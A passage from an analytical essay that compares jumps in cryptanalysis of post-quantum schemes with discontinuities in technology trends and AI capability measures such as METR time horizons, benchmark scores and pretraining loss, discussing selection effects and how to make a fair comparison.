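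Without a published operation count for the attack, readers can't tell whether the advance was modest or very large. Suppose the affected scheme had a security level of 128 bits. An attack requiring 2^115 operations and one requiring 2^85 could both be described as "no immediate threat to the public". If attacks had been improving by one bit a year, the first would represent 13 years of progress and the second 43.

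It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, the newest models may simply have become capable of finding it, much as two teams found the attack on SIKE at nearly the same time. Different weaknesses, perhaps in different schemes, would be stronger evidence that the models had improved generally, like Wang's series of attacks on hash functions. Here too, it would help to know how many schemes the models examined and which ones withstood attack.

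If the companies or somebody else eventually publish the attacks, the public record will probably show one sharp fall on the day of publication, even though the attacks may have been improved several times in private. Users may also have replaced the affected schemes by then, in which case the fall will do little damage, however sharp it looks on a graph.

There are good reasons to withhold an attack on cryptography that people still depend on. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whose company sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

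The precautions will nevertheless make progress harder for outsiders to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Similar safeguards already prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The team could test Mythos 5 only because it was working with researchers at Anthropic. If this continues, the public will learn what the strongest models can break mainly when the companies choose to announce it.

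## Comparison with technology trends and AI capability trends

Premise 4 of the argument is that other capability trends are not filtered the way cryptographic schemes are. The contrast with codebreaking is weaker if other fields also have strong selection effects, or if their progress is just as discontinuous without them.

### Two surveys of technological jumps

AI Impacts covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarized the project when it covered 37. Ten events produced a jump that was both large (at least a century of progress at the earlier rate) and robust. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

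Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large and robust jump. This share is not a reliable estimate of the normal rate, because AI Impacts found its trends by looking for suspected jumps. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. This produced about 90 suggestions, and AI Impacts investigated some of those for which it could find data. It warns that the set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and offers its results only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

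So premise 4 is true only in a narrow sense. The collections of broken schemes and of the trends we compare them with are both biased towards abruptness, and we don't know which bias is stronger.

A few of the trends also resemble a list of schemes in current use. AI Impacts tracked both the tallest structures ever built and the tallest ones standing at the time, and leaving out lost buildings changes which of the others look like leaps. Rouen Cathedral, completed in 1876, was shorter than the all-time record but counts as a jump of more than 100 years among the freestanding structures of its day. The Eiffel Tower is a jump of about 10,000 years on the all-time list but only 54 years on the list of existing structures.

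Most progress was gradual, even in a collection of trends chosen for their jumps. Large and robust jumps make up 1.4% of new data points and account for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

To get a less biased sample, the researcher Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He judged each one mainly by reading its Wikipedia article. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list.

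Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. A little evidence supports the guess. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on his list, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big, and had found large and robust jumps in three. Three-sevenths of 12 is about five, close to his four. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 13% to 38% for 12 in 50 and from 2% to 19% for 4 in 50.

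His method relies on one person's quick judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. Wikipedia's list probably leaves out thousands of forgotten technologies that improved slowly. Still, the drop from 32% to 8% suggests that asking people for examples of discontinuities may inflate the apparent rate several times.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

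One of AI Impacts' ten events shows how a threshold can produce a jump without cipher designers or attackers. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and by 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 26 knots (30 miles an hour). In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. AI Impacts calculates that this was a discontinuity of 351 years, which implies that the record had been rising by little more than a fifth of a knot a year.

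AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the official records from 1903 to 1976. It occurred in 1956. Before then, the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year.

The important advance in 1919 was in range. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. The transatlantic record therefore reflected sixteen years of improvements in aircraft speed all at once, on the day of the first crossing.

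The transatlantic record lists speeds in knots, a graded measure, but it still jumped because an aircraft's speed counted only once it could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Recording the cost of attacks instead of whether a scheme is broken might likewise leave some artificial jumps in codebreaking, because an attack's cost counts only once the attack works on the full scheme. The 2017 and 2021 attacks on altered versions of SIKE, however fast, did not appear on a graph of the cost of breaking the real scheme, just as aircraft that could not yet cross the ocean did not appear in the transatlantic record. The parallel is imperfect because the 2022 attack also needed a new idea, Kani's theorem.

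Some threshold effects are predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires around 7,000 knots. When the Soviet Union first successfully tested such a missile in 1957, the record for sending a military payload across the ocean jumped by about 500 years of progress. Grace notes that someone who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted this. People who follow partial attacks in codebreaking are in a similar position, although they seldom know how much more an attack must improve before it succeeds.

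### Benchmarks built from tasks that models fail

The filter on AI trends is much closer to the one in cryptography. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Its makers want it to stay useful for as long as possible, so they often leave out tasks that current models can already do. Scores then start near zero for the same reason that newly selected schemes start with a known failure rate of zero.

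This filter can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't changed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its chance on each of the mixed tasks is 50%, and somebody builds a benchmark from the tasks it failed on one attempt. A third of the benchmark then consists of mixed tasks. GPT-5 starts with a score of zero because of how the tasks were chosen, and on a second attempt it scores about 17%. A newly selected scheme's clean record is likewise partly a result of how the scheme was chosen.

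FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best models solved very few of the problems when Epoch released it in July 2025, and later models have scored far higher. The rise is too large to be explained by a second attempt at the same level of ability, so AI models did become much better at mathematics. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether they improved steadily or in a burst.

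METR's preferred measure, the time horizon, helps show why. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. On a hypothetical benchmark, every task takes an expert eight hours. The best model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, and each doubling triples the model's odds of success on a task.

| Month | Time horizon | Score on the benchmark |
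|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 10% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 25% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 75% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 90% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 96% |

The score rises by about six points in the first four months and by 50 points between months 8 and 16, even though the time horizon grows at the same rate throughout. When models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers usually move on to a harder one where scores are near zero. Someone who looked only at the hardest current benchmark would see one after another seem to fall suddenly. People who follow a benchmark can still watch its scores climb, but users of a cipher see only that it is unbroken.

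Marking each task as simply right or wrong adds another threshold. Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 70% of the time gives the whole answer correctly about 3% of the time. This rises to about 35% when accuracy per digit is 90%, and to about 90% when it is 99%.

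Critics replied that the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters, since nobody wants a sum with one wrong digit. The same is true of encryption, because a bank mainly cares whether anyone can read its messages. Other researchers reported in 2024 that, even with graded scores, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model became good enough at predicting text. All-or-nothing scoring therefore accounts for some of the sudden improvements, but probably not all.

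### Graded measures of AI also change slope

If benchmarks exaggerate the jumps, graded measures should show smoother progress. They mostly do, but that progress has sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth may have accelerated since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest time horizon of any public model rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

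That is nearly five doublings in 20 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the same gain would have taken 33 months, so the discontinuity would be only 13 months even if the whole gain had come from a single model. Progress this fast makes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold almost impossible to reach, because a single model would have to multiply the time horizon by more than 130,000, for example from an hour to over 60 years of full-time work.

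Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look larger in slow fields. The computation needed to break SIKE had been flat for years before 2022, so almost any large fall would have counted as decades of progress. This makes codebreaking look more discontinuous than AI, independently of which schemes people deploy.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The enlarged set still contained few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, and its November update added longer tasks.

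The human side of the measure also has a selection effect. For most tasks, METR estimates the difficulty only from the people who completed them, leaving out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Selection therefore made the models' level look too low but barely affected their measured rate of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining bias, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people.

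METR's time horizons may be too high for ordinary work, because its tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to check automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that progress on real work is slower than the benchmarks suggest.

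Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. On a graded scale, though, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful designs would not have shown this improvement, because it would have stayed at zero all year.

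A second graded measure is pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is lower the better it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI recently published this loss for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

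Nine months at the new rate would put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts would not call that a moderate discontinuity, and it treats a sustained speedup as a new trend rather than a series of jumps. But the change is still a sharp break in a measure that has no pass mark and does not exclude tasks that models can do.

A sharp break in the loss can occur even when researchers' ideas improve steadily. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements, and that these took effect together when a larger training run succeeded in about March 2026. If this is right, the break resembles the transatlantic flight, because steady progress had no visible effect until a separate obstacle was removed. gw offers this as the baseline against which to judge other explanations, and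 doesn't claim to have proved it.

The break is also absent from some graded measures. Techkoll reports that two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch and one from METR, show no matching change. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that pretraining loss does not measure this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the related point that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

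"Reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, sped up progress on several of Epoch AI's measures. Epoch found no acceleration on another measure, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The overall record follows whichever company is ahead, so it can show two breaks even though each company sped up only once. The transatlantic record also changed pace when aircraft took over from ships.

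### Two readings of the evidence

Selection may explain most of the difference between codebreaking and other fields. Large, robust jumps seem to be several times rarer in trends that were not found by searching for jumps. The threshold of crossing the Atlantic made steady improvement look like a jump, and thresholds on AI benchmarks can do the same. In codebreaking, the factoring records, which no deployment filter affects, have grown fairly smoothly.

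Alternatively, large jumps may remain even after we allow for these selection effects. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Physicists had understood the standard theory to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. The jump did not arise because someone had left warmer superconductors out of the record. The discrete-logarithm records of 2013 are a similar case within cryptanalysis.

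The second reading is right about the size of the jumps, since selection can't raise a superconductor's transition temperature or reduce the work needed to attack SIKE by 89 bits. But it relies on famous examples, which are a poor guide to how often such jumps happen. It also weakens the contrast in premise 4, because it implies that other fields have real jumps too.

### Steps of a fair comparison

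To find out whether codebreaking has more jumps than other fields, somebody would have to treat both in the same way:

1. Count every scheme in a group chosen in advance, including those that nobody has broken, and do the same for the technologies.
2. Use a graded measure, such as attack cost in bits, and settle the scale before looking at the results.
3. Date progress from the first partial attack, even if it works only on a weakened version.
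4. Include failed attempts, with the effort behind each one.

AI Impacts had to account for possible missing records when it examined Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which set a transatlantic speed record in 1973. It had found no records for the previous 15 years, and a missing one could have made gradual progress look like a jump. A slower flight in 1979 used an aircraft from 1965, so AI Impacts recalculated the discontinuity as if a similar flight had taken place in 1965. The discontinuity was still around 20 years.

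The tally of six demonstrated breaks among 48 schemes passes the first step, because Bernstein followed every submission that had no known break in January 2019. It fails the second step because "demonstrated" is another yes-or-no measure. Three of the six attacks exploited faults in how designers had assembled a scheme, which leaves LUOV, Rainbow and SIKE. The computation needed to attack Rainbow and SIKE fell by a large amount after years of study. Someone would have to reconstruct the earlier figures for LUOV.

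A graded measure might also add cases. Cryptanalysts broke six more of the 48 schemes on paper, with attacks that take between 2^70 and 2^97 operations. If the best earlier attacks took about 2^128, each scheme lost at least 31 bits of security, but we don't know whether it lost them all at once. The number of schemes with a large jump could therefore be from two to nine, or 4% to 19% of the 48.

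The third step makes Rainbow's fall look less isolated, because a 20-bit advance preceded it. It makes less difference for SIKE, because the earlier warnings all concerned altered versions of the scheme. Nobody can carry out the fourth step, because cryptanalysts kept no common record of how hard they tried to break the other schemes.

Measured per year, codebreaking seems to jump more often than technology in general, even though its raw share of 6 in 48 is about half of Sempere's 12 in 50. The raw shares cover different lengths of time. Bernstein's schemes had less than five years in which to fail, while some of Sempere's technologies have existed for centuries. Six in 48 works out at nearly 3% a year. For technologies that had a big discontinuity, Sempere found an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if later. That suggests about 1% a year for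 those technologies and roughly a quarter of 1% for the whole list.

The annual rates aren't comparable either. Sempere asked whether a technology had ever leapt forward, while Bernstein asked whether a particular design had failed, which is closer to measuring a failure rate than the pace of progress. The samples were also selected differently, since Sempere's technologies were important enough for an encyclopedia to list them, whereas Bernstein's schemes were in the group of 48 because nobody had yet broken them.

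The unit of counting may matter most. Sempere counted aviation as one technology, however many models of aircraft it includes. Grouping the 48 post-quantum schemes by their underlying mathematics in the same way gives about five fields. Two of these, systems of quadratic equations and walks between curves, each had a large jump, so the same two events give a rate of 40% of fields instead of 4% of schemes.
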